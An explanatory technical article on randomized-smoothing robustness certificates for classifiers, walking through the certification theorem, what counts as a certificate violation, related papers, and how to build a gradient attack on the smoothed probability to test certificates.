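# Testing Randomized-Smoothing Certificates with Adaptive Attacks

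## What a randomized-smoothing certificate promises

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier a provable guarantee against small malicious changes to its input. Neural networks that classify images are accurate on ordinary pictures, but someone who knows the model can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that is too slight for a person to notice but makes the model return a different label. A classifier built by randomized smoothing labels many copies of the picture, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the most common label. One can use the vote counts to compute a radius around the picture and prove that no perturbation shorter than this radius changes the answer. The radius, together with its proof, is called a robustness certificate.

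Researchers became interested in proofs because many proposed defences withstood every attack their designers tried, only for other researchers to break most of them with stronger attacks. Certification was meant to end this cycle, but the early methods analysed the network's internals, and the exact ones did not scale past about 100,000 activations. Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the network's size does not matter. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a provable defence, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) introduced the version that became standard in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, where they proved a guarantee with the largest radius that the vote counts alone can support.

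### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The original model is called the base classifier, f. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as an image's pixel intensities on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise adds to each number an independent random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is the same for every pixel and every image. Given one noisy copy of x, f returns one label. The smoothed probability of a label at x is the exact probability, over all possible noise, that f returns that label. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label with the highest smoothed probability. With only two labels, this is the one whose smoothed probability exceeds 1/2.

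The standard theorem measures the length of a perturbation as ordinary Euclidean distance (the ℓ₂ norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

The noise is far larger than this. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has a length of about 194. Smoothing works because the noise is so large. If an attacker shifts the image by 0.5, the cloud of noisy copies around the new point still shares about 62% of its probability mass with the cloud around the old one. If f gives the same label to nearly all of the old cloud, it must also give that label to much of the new one. The smoothed probability therefore changes gradually between neighbouring images, even where the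 base classifier's label changes abruptly.

Smoothing lowers accuracy because f has to classify noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on such images, but the accuracy of their smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. The guarantee does not depend on how f was trained.

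The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the program that approximates it. For a large neural network, nobody can compute g's probabilities exactly, because they are averages over infinitely many noise vectors. In practice, a finite-sample classifier labels a limited number of noisy copies of the input and decides from the counts. PREDICT, the version Cohen and colleagues describe, returns the most common label only if its lead over the runner-up is too large to attribute to chance, and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when using 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

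### The certification procedure

Certifying an input takes many more noisy copies than classifying it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, CERTIFY, runs as follows.

1. Draw n₀ noise vectors, run f on the n₀ noisy copies of x, and take the most frequent label as the candidate. They used n₀ = 100.
2. Draw n new noise vectors, with n = 100,000 in their experiments, and count how many of these copies f gives the candidate label. Call the count k.
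3. Compute from k and n a lower bound, p_A, on the smoothed probability of the candidate label. This is the clean lower bound, clean because nobody has attacked x yet.
4. If p_A is greater than 1/2, return the candidate label with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If not, abstain.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so Φ(t) is the probability that a draw falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, maps a probability back to t. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28. The radius grows with the noise level and with the certainty of the vote.

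The procedure uses separate draws to choose the label and to compute the bound because the bound in step 3 is valid only for a label fixed in advance. The winning label's share of a vote tends to be slightly higher than its true probability, so a bound computed from the same votes would be biased upward. If step 1 picks the wrong label, its count in the fresh draws will normally be low and the procedure will abstain, so the only harm is a wasted run.

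For step 3, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from an exact interval for a proportion that dates from 1934. The bound, p_A, is the value of p at which n draws would give k or more votes with probability exactly α. If the true probability were any smaller, a count as high as k would have a chance below α. The bound does not rely on a normal approximation, and it exceeds the true smoothed probability in at most a fraction α of certification runs. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001.

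The failure level α applies to each input separately and bounds the probability that random noise samples drawn during certification lead to a false certificate. Certifying 1,000 images at α = 0.001 can therefore produce up to one false certificate on average, even if the code and the theorem are correct.

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and about 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the candidate label. The clean lower bound is then 0.90, slightly below the observed share, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. Reaching the same bound with fewer draws requires a larger share of the votes, about 929 of 1,000 or 99 of 100.

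The number of draws also limits the radius that can be certified. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n). For 100,000 draws and α = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, however robust g is. For σ = 0.5, the maximum is about 1.9. This limit is visible in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, who at this noise level correctly classified and certified 29% of images at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2.0.

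### Where the radius comes from

Suppose there are only two labels, A and B. The certification run has established only that f returns A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A. The proof uses nothing about f's architecture or smoothness. An attacker now adds a perturbation δ, which centres the noise at x + δ instead of x. How low can the probability of A fall?

Cohen and colleagues answer this by finding the worst case among all base classifiers that fit the measured probability. The worst-case classifier labels as A a region that contains a share p_A of the noise around x and as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. One can build this region by adding points in order, starting where the noise density around x + δ is smallest relative to the density around x, and stopping when the region contains a share p_A of the noise around x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result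 in hypothesis testing, proves that no other region with that share contains less of the noise around x + δ. The lemma was originally used to identify the test that detects an effect most often for a given rate of false alarms, which is a trade-off of the same form.

For two Gaussians with equal σ, the ratio of the densities at a point z is exp(δᵀz/σ² + b), where b does not depend on z. The ratio varies only with how far z lies in the direction of the attack, δ, so the points where it falls below a cut-off form a half-space. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ.

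What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Measure position along the direction of δ, starting from x. Noise around x gives positions with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a boundary at σΦ⁻¹(p_A) leaves exactly p_A on the A side. Noise around x + δ has its mean at ‖δ‖, the length of the perturbation. The boundary stays where it was, and the share on the A side drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

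This expression is the probability floor, the lowest smoothed probability of A that the theorem allows at distance ‖δ‖. It stays above 1/2 as long as the quantity inside the outer brackets is positive, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This bound is the radius in step 4. The number of pixels does not appear in the expression because only the noise along the direction of the attack matters.

With σ = 0.5 and a clean lower bound of 0.90, the floor falls as follows.

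| Length of the perturbation | Probability floor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 |

If the clean lower bound is correct, no perturbation at distance 0.5 can bring the smoothed probability below about 0.61. Inside the radius, this is a stronger claim than that the label stays the same. The probability still has a floor beyond the radius, but that floor no longer guarantees the label.

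Salman, Yang and colleagues, who also built the first direct attack on a smoothed classifier, give a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). It makes the guarantee easier to remember by showing that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability cannot change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. In the example, this value starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so it can reach zero, where the probability is 1/2, only at a distance of at least 0.64.

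With more than two labels, the general radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper bound on the smoothed probability of the runner-up label. CERTIFY sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In practice this reduces the radius only slightly, because the remaining votes tend to go to a single label, as Cohen and colleagues observed.

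Cohen and colleagues call their guarantee tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved if p_A is all one knows about f. A linear base classifier can have the same p_A, and its smoothed version changes its answer just beyond R. A given network may be far from this worst case. When the base classifier is linear, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary, but Cohen and colleagues also construct a smoothed classifier that no perturbation can change and whose certified radius is arbitrarily small. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. When noise is added to an input at zero, f returns B about 46% of the time. It returns B less often around any other input, so g returns A everywhere. The certificate at zero still has a radius of only 0.1, because a linear classifier with its boundary at that distance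 would also return A 54% of the time.

The gap also appears outside constructed cases. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) define a certificate as a lower bound on the label's probability after attack, taken over all classifiers that respond to the noise as the real one does. They compare it with the bound that full knowledge of the classifier would give. The certificate falls further below that bound where the decision boundary curves sharply and, for some boundaries, as the input dimension grows. They then tested image classifiers smoothed with uniform instead of Gaussian noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the label's probability rose when they widened the noise, which for uniform noise is a sign that the certificate understates the robustness.

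### Thresholds other than one half

A majority vote is only one way to decide. A safety filter may block a request as soon as, say, a tenth of the noisy copies look unsafe. Its decision threshold τ is then 0.1, and an attacker who wants the request to pass must push the smoothed probability of "Unsafe" all the way down to that level. The floor gives the radius directly. Requiring Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) to stay above τ and solving for the distance yields

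R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

When τ = 1/2, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the majority-vote formula. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, a threshold of 0.1 gives a radius of about 1.28, twice the majority-vote figure, while a threshold of 0.7 gives only 0.38. Lowering the threshold increases the radius, but the filter then also blocks harmless requests when a small share of their noisy copies happen to look unsafe.

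*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the radius in this general form and uses a threshold far below 1/2 to certify the "Unsafe" verdicts of a filter that reads a text and an image together. Noise on text replaces or masks whole tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, so the density ratio in the Neyman–Pearson argument takes only discrete values, and many different texts can share the same one. A cut-off on the ratio may then not match p_A exactly, so the worst case has to count some texts fractionally, and the radius has no simple formula. Delattre and colleagues show that adding Gaussian noise to the image makes the combined ratio continuous again, which leaves a single cut-off that can be found numerically. The certified budget combines a number of altered tokens with a radius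 for the image. Certifying text and image separately does not give this joint guarantee, because an attack that stays within both separate limits can still change the filter's decision.

### A bound from below and a bound from above

Every input has some true distance to the nearest perturbation that changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Nobody knows this distance for a large network, but it can be bounded from both sides. A valid certificate gives a lower bound, and a successful attack gives an upper bound, since the nearest such perturbation cannot be further away than the one the attack found. If an attack on the example above changed the answer at distance 1.1, the true distance would lie between 0.64 and 1.1. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses these bounds to argue for attacks that look for the shortest possible perturbation, as a way to learn how tight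 certificates are.

An attack that finds nothing at distance 1.1 does not change the upper bound, because the search may have missed a perturbation that exists. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) makes this point for neural networks in general. For a whole test set, *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness for deep networks, describes verification as a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the stated conditions. Accuracy under one particular attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

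In the example, an attack that succeeded at distance 0.5 would put the upper bound below the lower bound, which is impossible if both are correct. Because the certificate has a proof behind it, one might expect never to see this, and it is reasonable to ask why anyone should use computing time to look for it.

The reason is that the theorem is about g, Gaussian noise and exact numbers, while a certificate is the output of a program. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) calls a radius sound if no perturbation within it changes the answer, and complete if any larger radius would contain one that does. The paper distinguishes the ideal radius from the one an implementation computes, and soundness has been proved only for the ideal radius. It classes randomized smoothing as an approximate method, meaning that it is sound only with probability 1 − α and need not be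 complete. Even this weaker guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, list several premises of the certificate that papers rarely mention. The noise draws must be independent samples from a true Gaussian. Computers round numbers, so they cannot meet this requirement exactly, and the paper shows that rounding can produce false certificates. The base classifier must also have no memory, meaning that its output on one noisy copy may not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. They give the example of a function that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 from then on. A certification run within the first million calls would find perfect agreement and issue a large radius for the answer 0, but every later call would return 1. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*,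 show that tampering with the random number generator can also make the certificates misstate the robustness.

Programming mistakes can also make the printed radius wrong, even though the proof remains valid. A programmer might reuse the first set of draws for the second count, enter σ on a scale of 0 to 255 where the code expects 0 to 1, or certify one version of a model and deploy another. An attack on the smoothed probability can reveal some of these mistakes without anyone knowing beforehand which one is present, because it only needs to find an input within the budget where the certified answer fails. If the attack finds no such input, that does not show the certificate is correct. Voráček and Hein computed certificates for ordinary image classifiers with their own sound procedure and found them very similar to those from the usual unsound one. They still declined to trust the usual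 procedure because "a lack of a counterexample is not a proof of the correctness".

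## Stating what would count as a violation

An attack on a smoothed classifier can succeed in at least five senses, most of which are compatible with a correct certificate. The running example has σ = 0.5, a clean lower bound of 0.90 for label A, and a certified radius of 0.64. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ of length 0.5 and reports success. Whether this result contradicts the certificate depends on what the attacker measured.

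| What the attacker found at distance 0.5 | Does it contradict the certificate? |
|---|---|
| The base classifier labels the attacked image B when it sees that image without noise | No |
| The base classifier labels one noisy copy of the attacked image B | No |
| The finite-sample classifier returns B, for example because 52 of 101 noisy copies received that label | Not by itself |
| The smoothed probability of A is 0.48, below the threshold of 1/2 | Yes |
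| The smoothed probability of A is 0.58, above the threshold but below the floor of 0.61 | Yes |

If f misclassifies the noiseless image x + δ, that is not evidence against the certificate, because the smoothed probability is an average over noisy copies in which any single point has zero weight. Changing f's label at x + δ alone would not change g. Cohen and colleagues point out that in high dimensions almost none of the noise falls near the image, so even f's labels in a small neighbourhood of x + δ contribute very little to the average. Ordinary attacks on neural networks produce this kind of misclassification.

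A misclassified noisy copy does not violate the certificate either. If the smoothed probability is 0.90, f gives a different label to 10% of noisy copies even without an attack, and at distance 0.5 the floor on the smoothed probability allows that share to rise to 39%. An attacker who searches for a perturbation and a noise vector that together fool f will easily find such a pair.

A flipped vote comes closer to a contradiction, but it can happen by chance. At distance 0.6, the floor is about 0.53. If the smoothed probability of A is exactly at that floor, a majority vote over 101 noisy copies returns B about a quarter of the time, even though g still returns A. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly will therefore soon see a B.

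Cohen and colleagues prove that PREDICT returns a label other than g's with probability at most α, but this guarantee does not limit how often PREDICT abstains. They describe an attacker who looks for a perturbation just inside the radius where A has slightly more than half of the smoothed probability and B slightly less, so that PREDICT usually abstains. In the running example, suppose A's smoothed probability at distance 0.5 were 0.61. With 100 noisy copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT needs at least 67 votes for one label, so it would abstain about 87% of the time. These abstentions may matter a great deal to whoever runs the classifier, but g's label is still A, so they don't violate the certificate. For users worried about abstentions, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which A keeps a set lead.

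If PREDICT returns B inside the radius, the tester has some evidence of a violation, because each query would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning B if g still returned A. The strength of this evidence depends on how many queries the attacker made.

Even a true crossing of the threshold is a violation only if the perturbation lies within the certified radius. At distance 0.75 the theorem guarantees a smoothed probability of at least 0.41, so a probability of 0.45 changes the label without contradicting the theorem. The attacker must also measure distance from an input for which CERTIFY issued a certificate, though the certified label need not be correct. If g labels a picture of a cat "dog" and CERTIFY returns a radius for "dog", the certificate is valid as long as g labels every image within that radius "dog" too. A benchmark that counts wrong labels under attack would record a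 failure here, although there is no violation.

With more than two labels, the tester also has to know which radius the program printed. CERTIFY's radius guarantees that A keeps more than half of the smoothed probability, so if A's probability drops to 0.45 within that radius, the certificate is violated even if A is still the most common label. The larger radius, which uses a separate bound p_B for the runner-up, guarantees only that A stays ahead. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.60 and p_B = 0.20, which gives a radius of 0.27. At distance 0.25, A's probability must be at least 0.40. By the same worst-case argument, every other label's probability must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), or 0.37. A smoothed probability of 0.45 for A is consistent with this certificate, and a contradiction requires either A below 0.40 or another label above 0.37.

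### Why the floor is the sharper test

Inside the certified radius, the floor is above the threshold, so any perturbation that lowers the smoothed probability to the threshold also puts it below the floor. But the probability can fall below the floor without reaching the threshold. At distance 0.5, the floor for A is 0.61, so a measured value of 0.65 is consistent with the theorem. A true value of 0.58 would contradict it, but g would still return A, so checking only the labels would miss the violation.

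The perturbation leaves the label unchanged, so it is not a counterexample to the printed claim that nothing shorter than 0.64 changes the label. But the radius is the distance at which the floor reaches 1/2, so if the floor is wrong at 0.5, the proof of the radius no longer holds. Starting from a probability of 0.58 at the perturbed image, the theorem allows the probability to reach 1/2 after a further 0.10, which is 0.60 from the original image and inside the certified radius.

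If the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5, a value of 0.58 means that the smoothed probability at the unattacked image is at most 0.885. So either the clean lower bound of 0.90 is too high, or the noise, the arithmetic or the classifier differs from what the theorem assumes.

The floor test improves most on the threshold test near the original image. At distance 0.25, it detects any true value below 0.78, whereas the threshold test detects nothing above 0.50. At distance zero, it needs no attack, because a true smoothed probability of 0.85 for A at x would mean the clean lower bound of 0.90 was wrong. The two tests coincide at the edge of the radius. Beyond the edge, the theorem allows g to change its label, but a smoothed probability of 0.30 at distance 0.75 would still contradict the theorem.

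The advantage is larger for a filter with a low threshold, such as one that blocks a request whenever the smoothed probability of "Unsafe" is above 0.1. With the same clean lower bound of 0.90, its certified radius is 1.28, and the floor at distance 0.64 is 0.50. A true value of 0.40 at that distance would show that the certificate was faulty, even though the filter would still block the request because 0.40 is well above the 0.1 threshold.

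All these comparisons use the true smoothed probability, but a tester has only an estimate of it. A measured 0.58 contradicts the theorem only if the tester sampled enough noisy copies to rule out a true probability of 0.61.

### Comparing any two points

The floor compares an attacked image with the clean lower bound. A more general test compares any two images, u and v. If p(u) is the smoothed probability of A at u, then

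|Φ⁻¹(p(u)) − Φ⁻¹(p(v))| ≤ ‖u − v‖/σ.

The short proof by Salman and colleagues rests on this inequality. They derive it by showing that, among all base classifiers with the same smoothed probability at a point, the smoothed probability of a half-space classifier changes fastest.

Suppose an attack passes through an image at distance 0.4, where the smoothed probability is 0.80, and then moves 0.1 further in the same direction, where the probability is 0.65. Both values are above their floors of 0.68 and 0.61, so each image passes the floor test. But on the Φ⁻¹ scale the probability falls from 0.842 to 0.385, a drop of 0.46, and the theorem allows a drop of at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 over that distance, so the pair contradicts the theorem.

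The pairwise test needs no certificate, so a tester can also use it around inputs on which CERTIFY abstained. It detects probabilities that rise or fall too fast, and an attack already produces suitable pairs as it moves from one image to the next. But both probabilities are estimates, and the allowed change between nearby images is small, so the tester needs many noisy copies of each image to detect a change that exceeds the limit.

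The transformation by Φ⁻¹ makes the test more sensitive. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound on the probability itself, which can change by at most about 0.8 over a distance of σ. In the running example, the probability could fall from 0.90 to 0.10 at distance 0.5 without violating this bound, so testing against it would detect almost nothing.

The inequality holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, so a tester can apply it to the average of the network's confidence scores as well as to the share of votes. An average score above the bound would show that the noise or the code does not match the theorem, but it would not violate the certificate, which concerns votes.

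Two certificates can also contradict each other. Suppose CERTIFY returns label A with radius 0.64 for one image and label B with radius 0.50 for another, and the images are 1.0 apart. The point between them that is 0.55 from the first image and 0.45 from the second lies within both radii. Since g cannot return both A and B there, at least one certificate is false, even though neither image lies within the other's radius. A tester can look for such contradictions by running CERTIFY on attacked images and checking for pairs with different labels whose distance is less than the sum of their radii.

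### When the deployed classifier is random

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer object in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (2022) that the certified classifier does not exist in practice, and that the finite-sample classifier people deploy in its place is random. On the boundary between labels A and B, each label has a smoothed probability of 1/2, so the deployed classifier is equally likely to return either one, however many noisy copies it uses. An adversarial example can then no longer be defined as an input that the classifier gets wrong, because the same image can fool the classifier on one query and fail on the next.

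Maho and colleagues instead call an attacked image an adversarial example of level Pa if the deployed classifier, with new noise, has probability at least Pa of returning a label other than g's label for the original image. For a majority vote over n copies, let q be the average share of misread copies at which the majority is wrong with probability Pa. To reach level Pa, the attacked image must lower the smoothed probability of A to 1 − q, so it must lie at least σΦ⁻¹(q) beyond the certified radius.

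With 101 noisy copies, an attacker who wants to win the majority vote 95% of the time needs q to be about 0.58. The smoothed probability of A then has to fall to 0.42, which in the running example requires a distance of at least 0.74, compared with a certified radius of 0.64. With 10,001 copies, the extra distance shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.01. Maho and colleagues expect attackers to want success rates above 1/2, so they conclude that the certificate understates practical robustness even more than it understates the robustness of g.

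That expectation does not fit every attacker. Someone who can resubmit a request until it passes needs only a low-level adversarial example, and these can exist inside the radius. For example, the image at distance 0.6 flips a quarter of the votes, so its level is about 0.25.

The level helps test a certificate when combined with the floor. With two labels and an odd number of copies, a level above 1/2 means that the smoothed probability of A is below 1/2, which is a violation anywhere inside the radius. Closer to the original image, much lower levels also count as violations. At distance 0.5, where the floor is 0.61, a vote over 101 copies can go wrong at most about 1% of the time. An image there that made the vote go wrong one time in ten would contradict the theorem, even though the deployed classifier still answered A the other nine times.

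### Guarantees for one input and guarantees on average

Each certificate discussed so far applies to a single input and can fail with probability at most α. A single violation might therefore be bad luck, but it should not recur. If a tester reruns CERTIFY on the same image with new noise at α = 0.001, the chance of getting the same false radius again is at most 1 in 1,000.

A marginal guarantee limits the share of failures across a population of inputs, but a particular input may still fail every time. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose such a guarantee to save computation. Their method, ProxC, runs the computationally intensive certification only on a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled images, then sets a cut-off for a faster substitute, the base classifier's confidence score on a single noisy copy. For a new image,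 the system takes its label from a vote over 50 noisy copies and approves the label if one further copy scores above the cut-off. A false approval occurs when the system approves a label that an attack within the stated radius has flipped. The calibration keeps false approvals below a chosen share of all inputs, 5% in most of their experiments.

On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, ProxC reduced the number of noisy copies per image from 2,000 to 51. It approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary certification, and its error rate was 2.3%.

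Zargarbashi and colleagues write that the guarantee is not conditional on any particular input, class or subpopulation, so one falsely approved image does not refute it, even if that image is falsely approved on every attempt. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for one set can be higher. In one of their experiments the rate was 5.79%, which they count as consistent with the guarantee.

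To refute such a claim, a tester has to draw images at random from the population that supplied the calibration set, attack all of them, and divide the number of false approvals by the number of images drawn, including those the system rejected. The tester then repeats this with several calibration sets. Picking the images the attack works best on would invalidate the result, because the guarantee assumes an attacker can perturb inputs but cannot choose which inputs arrive.

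Dividing by all images also makes the guarantee weaker than it may sound. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC approved only 29% of ImageNet images, so a tolerance of 5% of all images would allow about one in six approvals to be false. The measured rate of false approvals at that radius was much lower, 0.26% of all images.

A variant of ProxC that needs less computation takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy copy. Its guarantee limits how often the system misclassifies a copy and also approves it, so a single such copy counts toward that limit, though it would be irrelevant to an ordinary certificate. An attack report is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows precisely which claim the attack tests.

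### A comparison that could not settle the claim

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) attacks a certified classifier, but the attack does not test its certificates. The classifier converts numerical features of a connection, such as packet sizes and port numbers, into text, which a fine-tuned language model labels as normal activity or one of several kinds of attack. Li adds noise only to the 14 to 27 features, depending on the dataset, that a remote attacker can set directly. The certified budget is a Euclidean radius within those features, so a change to any other feature, however small, falls outside it. Each certificate used 200 noisy copies, σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

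Li used a transfer attack, computing perturbations against an ensemble of decision trees and replaying them against the smoothed language model. The perturbations could change each feature by at most 0.05 in one set of runs and 0.15 in another, and the smoothed model classified each input by majority vote over 20 noisy copies. Under attack, between 91.4% and 100% of inputs kept their correct label. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that were both correctly labelled and certified, was between 59.4% and 81.7%. Robustness under attack was higher than certified accuracy in all four comparisons, as one would expect if the certificates were sound.

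Robustness under attack could have exceeded certified accuracy even if many certificates were false, because the two percentages have different denominators. Robustness under attack covers only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, whereas certified accuracy covers all inputs and counts errors and abstentions as failures. With an attack that did nothing, the first measure would be 100% and the second would be lower. The totals also don't show which inputs failed. On one dataset the attack flipped 8.6% of the correctly labelled inputs, and robustness under attack would still have been higher if every flipped input had been certified.

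The attacks and the certificates also used different budgets. The attacks limited the largest change to any single feature (an L∞ budget), while the certificates limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Changing 14 features by 0.05 each gives a Euclidean length of 0.05 × √14, or 0.19, and changing 25 features gives 0.25. Li compared these attacks with certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.05. At 0.15 per feature, the lengths can reach 0.56 and 0.75, but 200 noisy copies at this noise level cannot certify a radius above about 0.46. Some successful perturbations may therefore have been outside the Euclidean budget.

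A vote over 20 copies is also too noisy to identify a violation. Even at a smoothed probability of 0.61, such a vote goes to the wrong label about one time in ten. The search was probably weak too, since its success rate on the second dataset fell from 1.6% to zero when the limit per feature tripled, even though the larger limit still allowed every perturbation that the smaller one did.

Li acknowledges most of this. The paper calls the experiment a "consistency check", discusses both the denominators and the mismatch between the norms, and states that the ordering does not by itself validate the certificates. It also contains what a real test would need. On these two datasets, between 55% and 100% of inputs, depending on the model, have a correct label and a certified radius at least as large as the Euclidean length that a 0.05 attack can reach. Every such attack on those inputs therefore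 stays within the certified radius. If one of these attacks brought the true smoothed probability of the certified label below its floor, that would be evidence against the certificate.

### Writing the claim down

A tester can avoid these mismatches by writing out the whole claim before starting the attack. The noise in the claim must be fresh, which means that the system draws it after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. Otherwise the attacker could tailor the perturbation to the particular noise vectors. For a Gaussian certificate on a single input, the claim is:

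The probability of answer A under fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ stays above the threshold τ when input x is shifted by any perturbation of Euclidean length less than R. The procedure that computed R produces a false claim of this kind with probability at most α.

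## Building an attack on the smoothed probability

To test this claim, a tester looks for a perturbation shorter than R that makes the smoothed probability of A as low as possible. The usual search method for neural networks is projected gradient descent (PGD). The tester must first choose a measure of the model's error. PGD then starts from the original input and takes small steps, each in the direction that raises this error fastest. That direction is the gradient of the error with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, computes it in one backward pass. If a step makes the perturbation too long, PGD scales the perturbation back to the allowed length.

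Most attacks raise the base classifier's error at a single noiseless point, which may hardly affect the smoothed probability. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A elsewhere, with σ = 1. For an input at 1, an attack on f succeeds with a shift of 0.4. That shift lowers the smoothed probability of A only from 0.70 to 0.61, and no shift can bring it below 0.54.

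An attack on f can also miss a real violation. Suppose f returns A at every point within the certified radius of an image, so that no attack on f succeeds there. Nearly all noisy copies still land far outside that region, and f may label most of them B.

Salman and colleagues found indirect evidence of this mismatch when they used attacks for training. They trained some base classifiers on perturbations that fooled the base classifier, with or without noise added afterwards, and others on perturbations aimed at the smoothed classifier. The second group had higher certified accuracy after smoothing.

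### The log of an average and the average of logs

The smoothed probability is a share of votes, and votes are awkward for gradient methods. A tiny change to the image usually changes none of the votes in a finite sample, so the gradient of the vote count is zero almost everywhere. Salman and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that the network computes before it picks a label. Write F_A(z) for the probability that the network gives to label A on input z, and η for a random noise vector. Their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for the perturbation δ of length at most r that maximises

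J(δ) = −log E[F_A(x + δ + η)],

where E denotes the average over the noise. Maximising J is the same as minimising the average probability of A. Salman and colleagues use the input's true class as A, but a tester should use the certified label, which may be wrong.

Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried a similar attack that takes the log before averaging, maximising E[−log F_A(x + δ + η)]. They acknowledged that this was "not actually the attack objective of interest". The two objectives can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Suppose there are two labels and two noisy copies, and the network gives A a probability of 0.90 on both copies before any attack. Perturbation P sharply lowers A's probability on the second copy and leaves the first unchanged, while Q lowers it moderately on both. The probabilities are invented, and the logs are natural logs.

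| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A on the first copy | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Probability of A on the second copy | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Votes for A | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Average probability of A | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| −log of the average (SmoothAdv) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Average of −log | 3.51 | 0.92 |

SmoothAdv's objective ranks Q above P, and Q flips both votes. The average of logs ranks P well above Q, although P flips only one vote, because −log keeps growing as an already misclassified copy becomes more wrong. Lowering the second copy's probability under P from 0.001 to 0.0001 would raise the average of −log by another 1.15, but it would lower the average probability by less than 0.001 and change no votes.

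The gradients differ in the same way. With m noisy copies, each objective's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of −log F_A on the individual copies. The average of logs weights every copy by 1/m, while SmoothAdv weights copy i by Fᵢ/(F₁ + … + F_m), where Fᵢ is the probability of A on that copy. Under P, the first copy would receive 99.9% of the weight, so the next step would depend almost entirely on the copy that still votes for A.

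Salman and colleagues describe using the average of logs as searching for an adversarial example of the base network that survives noise, whereas SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed model itself. They call this difference crucial in practice. Cullen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attack the class averages, and they describe Expectation over Transformation, a general method for attacking randomised systems, as attacking each noisy sample.

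### The algorithm

Nobody can compute the average over all noise, so the attack averages over m draws instead. It takes T steps of size s, as follows.

1. Start with δ = 0, or with a random perturbation no longer than r.
2. Draw m noise vectors η₁, …, η_m from the noise distribution that the certificate uses.
3. Run the network on the m copies x + δ + ηᵢ and average the probabilities it gives to A.
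4. Take −log of this average and compute its gradient with respect to δ by backpropagation.
5. Divide the gradient by its length, multiply it by s, and add the result to δ.
6. If δ is now longer than r, multiply it by r/‖δ‖, which shortens it to length r and keeps its direction.
7. Go back to step 3, or to step 2 for new noise, until the attack has taken T steps.
8. Draw fresh noise, run the base classifier on noisy copies of the final x + δ, and count the votes for A.

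The vote count in step 8 depends only on the final perturbation and the real classifier, so a badly chosen gradient or step size can make the search miss a violation but cannot create a false one. This makes it safe to experiment with the earlier steps of the attack.

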